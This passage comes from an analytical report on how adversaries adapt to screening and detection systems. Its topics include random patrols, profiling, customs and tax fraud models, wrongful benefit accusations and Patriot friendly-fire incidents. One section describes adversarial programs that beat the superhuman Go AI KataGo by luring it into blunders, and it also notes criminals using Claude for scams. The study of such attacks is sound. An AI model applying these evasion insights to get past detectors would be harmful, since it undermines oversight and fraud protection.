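| 4 | 10 | −5 | −10 | −2 | 67% |

If the guards always protect targets 3 and 4, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 2. No other fixed arrangement does better. If the guards instead move at random, covering each target for the share of time in the last column, the attacker expects to gain nothing from attacking any of them. Guarding target 1 slightly less makes it the attacker's best choice, and the defender then loses only about 0.5.

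Randomness alone is not enough, though. If the guards cover each target half the time, the attacker strikes target 4 and the defender loses 6 on average, three times the loss under the best fixed arrangement.

### An inspector and a profile

Suppose an inspector can search 10 of every 100 travellers, and a search always finds any contraband. If the inspector chooses travellers at random, each smuggler has a 10% chance of being caught, whatever she knows about the inspector's methods.

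The inspector then adopts a program that flags the 8 travellers in every 100 who best match a profile of past offenders. The inspector searches those 8 and another 2 chosen at random from the remaining 92. The profile fits half of the offenders who know nothing about it. These naive offenders have a 51% chance of being caught, 50% from the profile and 1% from the random searches. Offenders who have learned that the program does not flag them can be caught only by the random searches, so their chance is 2 in 92, or 2.2%.

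| Share of offenders who have learned | Caught by random search alone | Caught with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 51% |
| Half | 10% | 27% |
| 84% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 2.2% |

Let N be the share of naive offenders the inspector catches with the profile, L the share of informed offenders, and R the share caught by random search. The profile is worse than random search when the informed share of offenders exceeds:

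(N − R) ÷ (N − L)

The break-even share is 84% in the example. If a better program flagged 90% of naive offenders, the break-even share would rise only to 91%, and the inspector would still catch 2.2% of informed offenders.

The profile can also fail when offenders learn nothing about how it works, because those it does not flag remain free to try again. Suppose every offender keeps trying until the inspector catches her, and the program flags the same people each time. With random searches, an offender gets through 9 times on average before a search stops her. With the profile, the inspector stops half of the offenders on their first attempt, but the other half get through 45 times on average. The average across all offenders is 22.5 successful attempts, two and a half times as many as with random searches. If every offender instead gives up after a fixed number of attempts, the profile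 lets fewer offences through only when that number is below 20.

### Profiling airline passengers

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) reached the same conclusion about a real system. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed software that used a secret profile to select passengers for closer screening. The paper compared this software with randomly selecting the same number of passengers.

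Chakrabarti and Strauss argue that an organised group could discover which of its members the passenger-profiling system overlooked, without ever seeing the profile. The profile probably stayed the same for long periods, and passengers could tell when the system had selected them. In their simulations, a group with this knowledge did better against profiling than against random selection. Making the profile more accurate barely changed the result, because a group needs only one member who does not match it.

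In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, the loss from profiling was only a few percentage points, since every passenger still went through ordinary screening. They chose the detection rates themselves because the real ones were secret. Their conclusion applies to groups that have varied members and are patient enough to learn how the system decides. They accept that a profile may stop many people who act alone.

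The Reason Foundation, an American think tank, also called the existing profiling system flawed, but proposed replacing it with a new one that would pick out high-risk passengers and clear low-risk ones in advance. It pointed out that airports in Israel and Europe already sorted passengers by risk. Chakrabarti and Strauss interpret the Israeli example differently, because the airline El Al questions every passenger in person before judging their risk. They recommend spending more on the screening that every passenger goes through.

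Better risk scores alone would not solve the problem Chakrabarti and Strauss describe, because their result also held for accurate profiles. A game-based method, which assumes that attackers will observe the screening and respond to it, comes closer to solving it. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2018 that US authorities were evaluating such a method for screening airport passengers.

### Deliberate randomness

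Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one vehicle checkpoint a day, following a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who watched long enough could predict which road they would check. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, the program that replaced this sequence in August 2007. The program treats the airport as a security game and draws random schedules that favour the more important targets.

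The evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer is weak. Police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, a result Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but not conclusive. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), who helped develop the program, write that the police reported more arrests after they started using it. But a larger budget also paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one. There was no comparison group, and nobody can count the attacks that the schedules deterred.

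Calculations and laboratory tests were more favourable. In ARMOR's own model of attackers, three dog teams on its schedules did better than six assigned uniformly at random. In experiments where volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, ARMOR's schedules also did better than uniform ones in every condition. These comparisons show that random patrols work better when weighted towards important targets, as in the four-target example, but neither included the old predictable sequence.

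The Coast Guard in Boston adopted a similar program. Shieh (2012) shows that its patrols had followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another, and that the quiet day disappeared after the program began. A mock attack team judged the port harder to attack, and crews reported more illegal activity without any extra boats or staff. However, the crews also received better patrol guidance at the same time, and the Coast Guard did the evaluation itself.

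*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled 21-day comparison of two kinds of random schedule for fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. Officers were not told which kind they had. They caught 15.5 fare evaders per half hour with game-based schedules and 9.6 with uniform ones, a statistically significant difference. They never asked to leave a game-based schedule for a better spot, but did so on eight of the ten days with uniform schedules. The trial was too short for riders to learn the patterns, so it again shows the benefit of choosing good places to look rather than of being unpredictable.

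Evidence on predictability comes from a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations to keep their checkpoints at the best location or rotate them among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either, even though police had placed them where they expected the most benefit. A program that predicted the worst road from past records and sent every checkpoint there would have repeated the fixed-checkpoint policy.

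Banerjee and colleagues also found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour. The trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), estimates that the best policy would put half of the checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. These checks stop drivers from switching roads, a benefit that is missed if one counts only the drivers they catch.

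More enforcement can also help offenders learn to evade it faster. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's *Slippery Fish* (2022), a randomised trial in Chile, inspectors audited vendors who sold illegal fish, while mystery shoppers recorded what the vendors sold. Audits worked less well when they were frequent or followed a predictable schedule, because vendors learned how to avoid fines. Offenders cannot learn to evade a consumer information campaign by studying the inspectors, and in an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that such a campaign achieved two thirds of the gains of the best audit scheme.

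### When honest people pay for the defence

Many people who adapt to a system are applying for a loan, a job or a school place. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change his features at a cost before the Jury judges him. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes the change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury's score is the probability that its verdict is correct for his original features.

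For a broad class of costs, the Jury can get close to the best possible score by making the rule stricter to allow for the gaming it expects. Suppose 100 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the 40 who score above 60 are qualified. Any applicant can add up to 10 points before the cost outweighs the benefit of a place, for instance by paying for coaching that teaches nothing useful.

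| Pass mark | Who adds points | Wrong decisions per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60, and applicants do not know the rule | Nobody | 0 |
| 60, and applicants know the rule | 10 unqualified applicants | 10 unqualified people accepted |
| 70, and applicants know the rule | 10 qualified applicants | 0 |
| 70, but honest applicants refuse to add points | Nobody | 10 qualified people rejected |

If the school's earlier interviews led to 8 wrong decisions per 100 applicants, the pass mark of 60 would be worse than the interviews once applicants knew about it, even though it was perfect on past data. The pass mark of 70 restores the school's accuracy, but qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 must then pay for useless coaching or lose their places. If some applicants can afford coaching more easily than others, the burden is also unequal. An applicant who can add only 2 points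 needs a true score of 68 to pass, while one who can add 10 needs only 60.

Honest applicants need no extra preparation if the features are so hard to fake that the school can leave the pass mark unchanged. Extra preparation is also less of a concern if it makes applicants better at the work, because then the effort is not wasted.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link would cost a spammer revenue, while writing a longer message would cost almost nothing. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one once spammers adapted even slightly, and remained so when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. But the adaptation was simulated, and real spammers may find changes the researchers did not model.

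Keeping the rule secret is a common alternative, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. Designing a rule that allows for every reaction is not always feasible either, because when the costs of changing features follow no simple pattern, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable, under a standard assumption about what computers can do efficiently.

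### A superhuman Go program that lost to weak players

Even a system that is far better than people can have this problem. KataGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. The attacking programs do not play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

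The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against, so replacing KataGo with a competitor would not have been a reliable fix. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

The natural fix is adversarial training, which means training the program against the attack until the attack fails. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. Even if the training had stopped this attack, a new attacker might have found another.

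The break-even formula from the inspection example also applies here. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against trained attackers, while the human player it replaces would win half her games against either group. The program is the better choice unless more than 51% of its opponents are attackers. An online Go server would probably never reach that share, but an organisation defending itself against one determined enemy could face only attackers.

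### What makes predictability harmful

Opponents need trials to learn, so the difficulty and risk of each trial matter. KataGo's attackers could practise against it as often as they liked. A smuggler who tests the inspector's program with real contraband has a 51% chance of losing the contraband, but a traveller carrying nothing illegal only has to buy a ticket to find out whether the program flags her. Fraudsters can often submit many small claims, whereas a state has few chances to test another state's missile defence. Opponents learn less from each trial when they cannot see the outcome, which is why Chakrabarti and Strauss prefer luggage screening that passengers cannot easily observe.

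Opponents benefit from what they learn only while the rule stays the same. If the inspector changed the program often enough to keep the share of informed offenders at 60%, he would catch 22% of offenders, more than twice as many as with random searches. He would need several programs that work about equally well but flag different people, just as the police in Rajasthan needed three suitable roads.

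High stakes give opponents more reason to learn, and those with the most to gain may also do the most damage. The break-even share should therefore be measured by harm rather than by the number of offenders. If a fifth of offenders cause 90% of the harm and all of them have learned how the profile works, the inspector using it stops only 7% of the harm, less than the 10% that random searches would stop. His arrest figures would still look excellent, because he would catch about 41% of offenders.

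The profile does harm only because the inspector takes searches away from everyone else to use it. If he could add 8 searches and keep all 10 random ones, informed offenders would face 10 searches among 92 travellers, a 10.9% chance of capture. The combined searches would then catch at least as many offenders as the 10 random searches alone, however much offenders learned about the profile. If he has only 10 searches, he can limit the harm by using fewer of them on the profile. Using 4 instead of 8 would raise informed offenders' chance of capture from 2.2% to 6.3%, but he would catch fewer of the naive ones.

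## Fraud detection in tax, benefits, customs and banking

A tax, customs or benefits office can check only a small share of its cases, so how much fraud it finds depends largely on how it chooses them. Every alert that staff investigate takes time they could have spent on a tip-off, a case that looked odd to an experienced colleague, or a random check. Alerts take up this time even if no fraudster ever studies the office's methods.

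### From score to recorded outcome

In a typical fraud system, a model or a set of rules scores each case, and the office turns the highest scores into alerts. An investigator examines an alert and either clears the case or pursues it. The office then records the result, which may help train the next version of the model. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, point out that card-fraud investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and that the bank learns only later whether most other payments were fraudulent.

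An office can lose the benefit of a good fraud score at any later step. Because fraud is rare, most alerts can be false even when the model is accurate, as in the office with 10,000 cases. Investigators may also treat the model's cases differently from their own. If they open 80% of the cases they chose themselves but only 60% of those the model chose, the model's cases must contain a third more fraud on average to uncover as much per case selected. An office that records an honest mistake on a form as fraud harms the person who made it and trains the next model to flag people who make such mistakes.

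### Learning only from investigated cases

An office usually learns whether a case was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it, which economists call the selective labels problem. If a model picks all the cases to investigate, its choices determine what data it can later be trained on. Suppose a customs model was trained on few shipments of shoes from one country and gives them a low risk score. Officers do not inspect them, so no new record contradicts the score, and smugglers could use that route for years. The office's figures would not reveal this, because they count only the fraud among inspected goods, and the model may still be good at finding the kinds of fraud in its training data.

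Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) suggest that a model trained only on those claims can fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it sees. The model did learn the pattern when the insurer chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a claim rated at 40% was four times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 10%. The paper's general condition for when learning succeeds is a conjecture.

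The problem is less serious where victims report the fraud. Cardholders complain about payments they did not make, so a bank eventually hears about many frauds that its model missed, whereas nobody complains that an importer declared too low a price. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a contrary result from a study of card data, in which always checking the likeliest frauds taught the model the most. Cardholders' complaints may help explain this result. Another reason may be that card fraud is so rare that one more confirmed example teaches the model more than many confirmed genuine payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that a bank could not choose all its checks at random, because it would catch too little fraud in the meantime.

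### Random inspections at customs

Three African customs administrations used to inspect nearly every import, so their records show which goods were fraudulent whether or not a model would have picked them. Kim, Mai and colleagues (*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, 2020) used these records to replay several years of imports as if officers had gradually cut their inspections to 10% of goods. They retrained the model every week on the goods inspected up to then in the simulation. In one version, officers inspected only the goods the model rated most suspicious. In another, they chose 90% of their inspections that way and the rest at random.

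The table shows the extra duty each method recovered, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import records | 0.42 million | 1.93 million | 4.17 million |
| Share of goods that were fraudulent | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Random inspections only | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Model only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
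| 90% model, 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| 90% model, 10% goods chosen to teach the model (best method) | 61.8% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

In country T, inspections chosen by the model alone recovered little more duty than random ones, and the model's performance collapsed from time to time. Choosing a tenth of the inspections at random more than tripled the duty recovered. Trade there had shifted. For one group of goods, two countries had supplied most imports in 2015, but a third became the dominant source from 2017. If officers inspect only the goods a model already flags, the model gets few examples of such a change. Officers would even have done better by choosing every inspection mainly for the uncertainty of the model's prediction, which recovered up to 49.5%.

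In countries M and N, the random inspections made little difference. They did little harm because they replaced the least suspicious of the goods the model would have picked. An office cannot know in advance whether its trade will shift as country T's did, so inspecting a random share is a sensible precaution.

How much an agency learns from random inspections depends on the number of cases and how common fraud is. Country T handled about 16,000 import records a week, so about 160 random inspections would have found perhaps a dozen frauds. Country M's 20 or so weekly random inspections would have found one every three weeks. A small benefits office with a low fraud rate might wait years for enough examples of a new scheme. Choosing instructive cases should help such an office more than random choice, although in the three countries it added only about a point at most. *Customs Fraud Detection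 in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used data from four countries and found that each needed a different share of exploratory inspections, so 10% is not a universal rule.

In practice, the three countries inspected nearly all goods. On average, fewer than 10% of goods were fraudulent, so a perfect selector could have caught almost all the fraud with 10% of the inspections, and the percentages in the table are roughly shares of all the extra duty available. Compared with full inspection, the mixed method would have lost about 16% of that duty in country N and 43% in country T, while the model alone would have lost 84% in country T. Officers would have done 90% fewer inspections. Whether a country would be worse off depends on how the lost duty compares with the money saved on inspections and the reduced delays for honest importers.

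The replay also left out importers' reactions, and including them would probably make a predictable model look worse. One method that Kim, Mai and colleagues tested allows for these reactions by choosing its exploratory inspections at random when the model's recent results fall below a set level, since importers may have worked out how inspections are chosen.

### Senegal's inspectors against a risk score

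Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2019), the registration of a trial there, notes that inspectors' private knowledge could be valuable, but that leaving the choice to them allows discrimination. In the trial, inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and the other half was selected using a risk score.

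*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, in which inspectors first listed their own cases and the score then added the highest-ranked firms in each tax centre. The score was a fixed formula that combined ten indicators covering four years of tax records. Four indicators flagged contradictions, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its customs records implied. The other six flagged firms that looked odd beside similar ones, for example because their profit margins were unusually low. The researchers chose the weights by judgment because they wanted inspectors to understand the formula and had few digitised audit results to train a model on.

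Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the gap at 89%. The preliminary analysis in 2022 found similar rates of evasion under both methods, but inspectors found more evasion in total because they chose larger firms. According to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), World Bank analysts have since re-run the calculations behind the 47% figure.

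Inspectors could tell which cases were not their own because their spreadsheets labelled them "New methods", and they may have worked less hard on those cases. This weakens the trial as a test of the score's predictions, but it is still a good test of deploying the score, since inspectors in any office that adopts one may react the same way.

The 47% figure compares the inspectors' first choices with the first cases selected using the score. If the inspectors had chosen all the audits in the programme, they would have had to go further down their own lists, where the cases were presumably weaker. The score left the tax authority worse off only if those extra audits would have detected more than 53% as much evasion as the inspectors' first choices, which seems likely but is not certain.

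Better software would not have closed the gap. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they cite the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data as reasons. The preliminary results fit this explanation. The score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion in firms with outside records, such as customs data, and less likely in firms without them. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such records.

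### Where an algorithm chose better

Italy's tax agency audits only about 2% of sole traders' returns. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, used a database of about 19 million returns and 257,701 audits to estimate what the agency would gain if a model chose some of its audits. The 10% of audits the model rated least promising had produced only 3.1% of the evasion detected. Replacing them with audits of the returns the model rated highest would have raised detected evasion by 39% and the amount taxpayers paid back by 29%.

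Battaglini and colleagues got around the selective labels problem by using the five years the agency has to audit a return. For replacements, they considered only returns that the agency had passed over in one year and audited in a later one, so they knew what each audit had found. Because the agency had eventually chosen every replacement itself, the result does not show how the model would do on returns that auditors would never pick. It is also a calculation from past audits, in which no auditor had to act on the model's choices.

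In a more cautious version of the exercise, replacing the weakest tenth with returns of average promise still raised detected evasion by 6.5%. An office with a mediocre model might therefore do better to use it to cancel audits than to choose them, which would also spare many people who have probably paid what they owe.

Several differences could explain why the algorithm did better than human selection in Italy but worse in Senegal. The Italian model learned from a large record of past audits, which the Senegalese formula could not do. It also replaced only the weakest tenth of the auditors' selections, whereas the score in Senegal chose half of the programme's cases. Italian auditors could not put off the model's cases, as inspectors in Senegal could.

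Senegal itself does not seem to be the explanation. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that algorithms valued property for tax better than Senegalese officials did. The officials did worse because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision. An algorithm adds more where officials know less, as the earlier break-even formula for overlapping evidence implies.

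Random audits provide the cleanest evidence for training a model. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained theirs on years when Pakistan assigned income-tax audits completely at random. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial in Paraguay, scheduled to run until September 2026, that tests in live use a model for predicting import tax evasion.

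### Systems that accused the wrong people

In the tax and customs studies, a bad choice mostly wastes an inspector's time. In benefits, it can ruin the person accused.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let MiDAS, a rule-based computer system and not a learned model, decide without human review that people had committed fraud. When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. It also spread claimants' quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, which could make it look as if they had earned wages while claiming benefits. People found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

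The state later reviewed about 40,000 of the findings that MiDAS made on its own and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 findings in which a person played some part, 44% were wrong. The second figure is a poor estimate of the error rate under the old practice, because the two groups of cases may have differed, but it suggests that even limited human involvement prevented many false accusations.

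MiDAS was right about as often as the detector in the office example, but Michigan treated its alarms as findings of fraud instead of reasons to investigate. About 34,000 findings were wrong and 6,000 were right, so the system did more good than harm only if a wrong finding did less than 18% as much harm as a right one did good. It almost certainly did more harm than good, because someone wrongly accused over $5,000 of benefits owed $25,000 before interest. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had accused.

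A machine-learning model played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax administration used it to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores without being able to see the reasons for the scores. Foreign nationality and low income counted as signs of risk. The worst damage came later, when officials demanded that parents repay their entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

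The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also pursued many families without using a risk score, because they suspected the childcare agency those families used. Choosing files by hand under the same repayment rule would have ruined families too, though perhaps not so many from the same groups. Isolating the model's effect would require comparing it with manual selection. The repayment rule also made every false alarm far more harmful, so a model that might have been tolerable under a milder rule became dangerous.

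Rotterdam used a risk score to look for welfare fraud and later dropped it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) describes the score's bias by race and gender, which most affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. The paper argues that the city could have found the bias before using the score, by examining the categories built into it.

Amsterdam tested its system, Smart Check, first. This learned model used 15 pieces of information to label each welfare application as worth investigating or not. Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model to reduce it. The city then ran a pilot from April to July 2023 in which a member of staff checked the label, according to the City of Amsterdam's register of algorithms. Some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the city scrapped the system.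 MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with two partners, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective, despite having followed the recommended practices for building one.

The table sets these systems beside the two tax studies.

| System | How it chose cases | What followed an alert | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal's risk score | Fixed formula | An inspector's audit, if the inspector carried it out | 47% less evasion detected than with inspectors' choices |
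| Italian tax model | Learned model | Nothing, because the study used past audits | Up to 39% more evasion detected |
| MiDAS | Rules | Automatic penalty | 85% of findings wrong, against 44% where a person took part |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model | An official's review, then often full repayment | Severe harm, but no clean comparison |
| Smart Check | Learned model | An official's review | No improvement that justified keeping it |

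How each office handled alerts seems to have mattered more than the kind of software it used. In the table, simple rules caused the clearest disaster, and a learned model produced the best result. Amsterdam's model had serious faults, but it harmed far fewer people than MiDAS did because staff checked its output and the pilot lasted only a few months.

### Bank alerts and the analysts who clear them

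The law requires banks to look for money laundering, so a new model usually replaces older monitoring rules, such as an alert for every unusually large cash deposit. Large banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking group, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so about 96% of the alerts ended without a report. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to clear an alert, each report takes more than six hours of work.

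The share of alerts that are false is hard to know, because banks seldom learn whether a customer they reported was laundering money. Their records show only what analysts found suspicious. A model trained on those records learns to imitate the analysts, including their blind spots, and can score very well when tested against the same records.

In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested how a model's output affects fraud analysts, using real transactions and a model already in use. Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. They were less accurate when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation of the score recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. This is impairment in the sense used earlier, although only a handful of analysts took part. Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues later ran a similar experiment under more realistic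 conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if analysts work faster and cases are waiting. Suppose 15% of alerts are fraud, and an analyst clears 100 alerts a day and recognises 80% of the frauds among them. She catches 12 frauds a day. If seeing the AI's score lowers her detection rate to 76% but lets her clear 110 alerts, she catches about 12.5. If there are only 100 alerts to clear, she catches 11.4, fewer than she would without the score.

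### Fraudsters with AI tools

Some fraudsters also use AI. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, reported that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic described how criminals had used its Claude models to help create false identities and to write messages for romance scams. Both companies could report only the fraud they had caught, so their reports are weak evidence of the total amount of AI-assisted fraud.

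Easier forgery can weaken a fraud detector even if fraudsters know nothing about how it works. A convincing receipt used to be useful evidence because it took some effort to fake, but it stops being useful once anyone can produce one. Easier forgery also gives fraudsters more chances to test a system.

Exploratory checks offer some protection. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* tested a method that investigates some payments mainly to learn from them, using real card data and simulated fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The method caught more fraud than commonly used models that do not learn from new cases, particularly when fraud patterns changed. But the simulated fraudsters did not have language models or image generators, and real ones may change faster.

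### When nobody would otherwise look

Imperfect detectors are easiest to justify where there are far too many cases for people to review. Most customs offices inspect only about 1% to 5% of goods, and no staff could check every card payment. The realistic alternative is no review or random checks, and an imperfect model can do much better than either. In the customs replay, choosing 90% of inspections by model and 10% at random recovered five to eight times as much duty as random inspection alone. According to an IGC research summary, better targeting can also reduce unnecessary inspections, so honest firms may benefit too.

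Existing human or rule-based practices can have serious faults too. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms*, older American audit systems selected Black taxpayers disproportionately, even where other audits would have found more unpaid tax. A less biased model that finds more evasion would be an improvement, even if some bias remained. In banking, HSBC reported in 2023 that a machine-learning model built with Google had cut its alerts by about 60% and found two to four times as many suspicious cases as its previous system. Both companies had an interest in reporting a good result, but the old system was wrong so often that a large improvement is plausible.

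A bank can make an inaccurate detector worth using by limiting the harm a false alarm does. If one alert in 25 is right, acting on every alert is better than doing nothing only if the harm from a false alarm is less than about 4% of the benefit from a catch. A text message asking a customer to confirm a payment easily meets that condition, but freezing the account of someone whose rent is due that day may not.

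## Military warning, air defence and targeting

False alarms are more dangerous in air defence than in banking, where they can be made almost harmless. An air defence crew may have only seconds to choose between firing a missile and risking letting an enemy missile through, and it cannot take back a shot.

Defence also combines difficulties that arise separately in other fields. Attacks are rare, so many alarms are false even when the system seldom errs. The opponent studies the system and wants it to fail. Tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in war. In 1991 a US Army Patriot missile-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The government inquiry that Ding (2024) cites blamed a software timing error that grew the longer the battery ran without a restart.

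Even combat does not always settle how well a system works. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher et al., 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how many Scuds Patriot stopped, involving two official Army studies and two MIT scientists who examined the same war.

### A warning of an attack that never came

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes Soviet fears of retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve far more missiles than Oko was showing, and correctly reported a malfunction.

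Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In a crisis that raises the daily chance to one in 10,000, about one alarm in 11 is real. A government that launched its own missiles on every alarm would be far worse off than one with no warning system. The system is useful only if somebody can check an alarm against other evidence, and a missile's flight time leaves only minutes for that.

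### The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003

Patriot's performance during the invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of this problem in combat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did damage. But Patriot units also shot down two allied jets, killing three crew members.

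Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to mistake for one another.

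The Army at first told Patriot units not to use the automatic mode. It began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Scuds arrived too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. No Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in that war, although there were reports of close calls, and the Army became confident in the automatic mode. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect.

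The first jet that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to the Board, the electronic equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. Each battery also received little information from other radars, and such information could have corrected a mistake.

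After that, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would check again before anything fired. This precaution contributed to the loss of the second jet, a US Navy F-18. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to find, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

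An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the officer did not deserve a reprimand, since the crews in both cases did what they were trained to do. The Defense Science Board agrees that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Army investigators also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, because the crew has no basis for overruling it.

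Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. Yet those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements, because there were only nine real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Board considered the automatic procedures suited to heavy missile attacks, not to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

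### Was Patriot worse than nothing?

Patriot was probably much better than no missile defence. The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and a single Scud in 1991 killed more than nine times as many people as the two shootdowns did. It is harder to say whether the automatic mode was better than the semi-automatic one.

Suppose the automatic mode stops 95% of missiles and shoots down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, while the semi-automatic mode stops 60% and shoots down one per 100,000. Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, the automatic mode stops about three more missiles and shoots down 1.6 more aircraft. The automatic mode is better if a missile that gets through does more than about half as much harm as a shootdown. If the enemy fired only one missile, that missile would have to do nearly five times as much harm as a shootdown. The figures are invented,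 but the best setting still depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, which a crew cannot know in advance.

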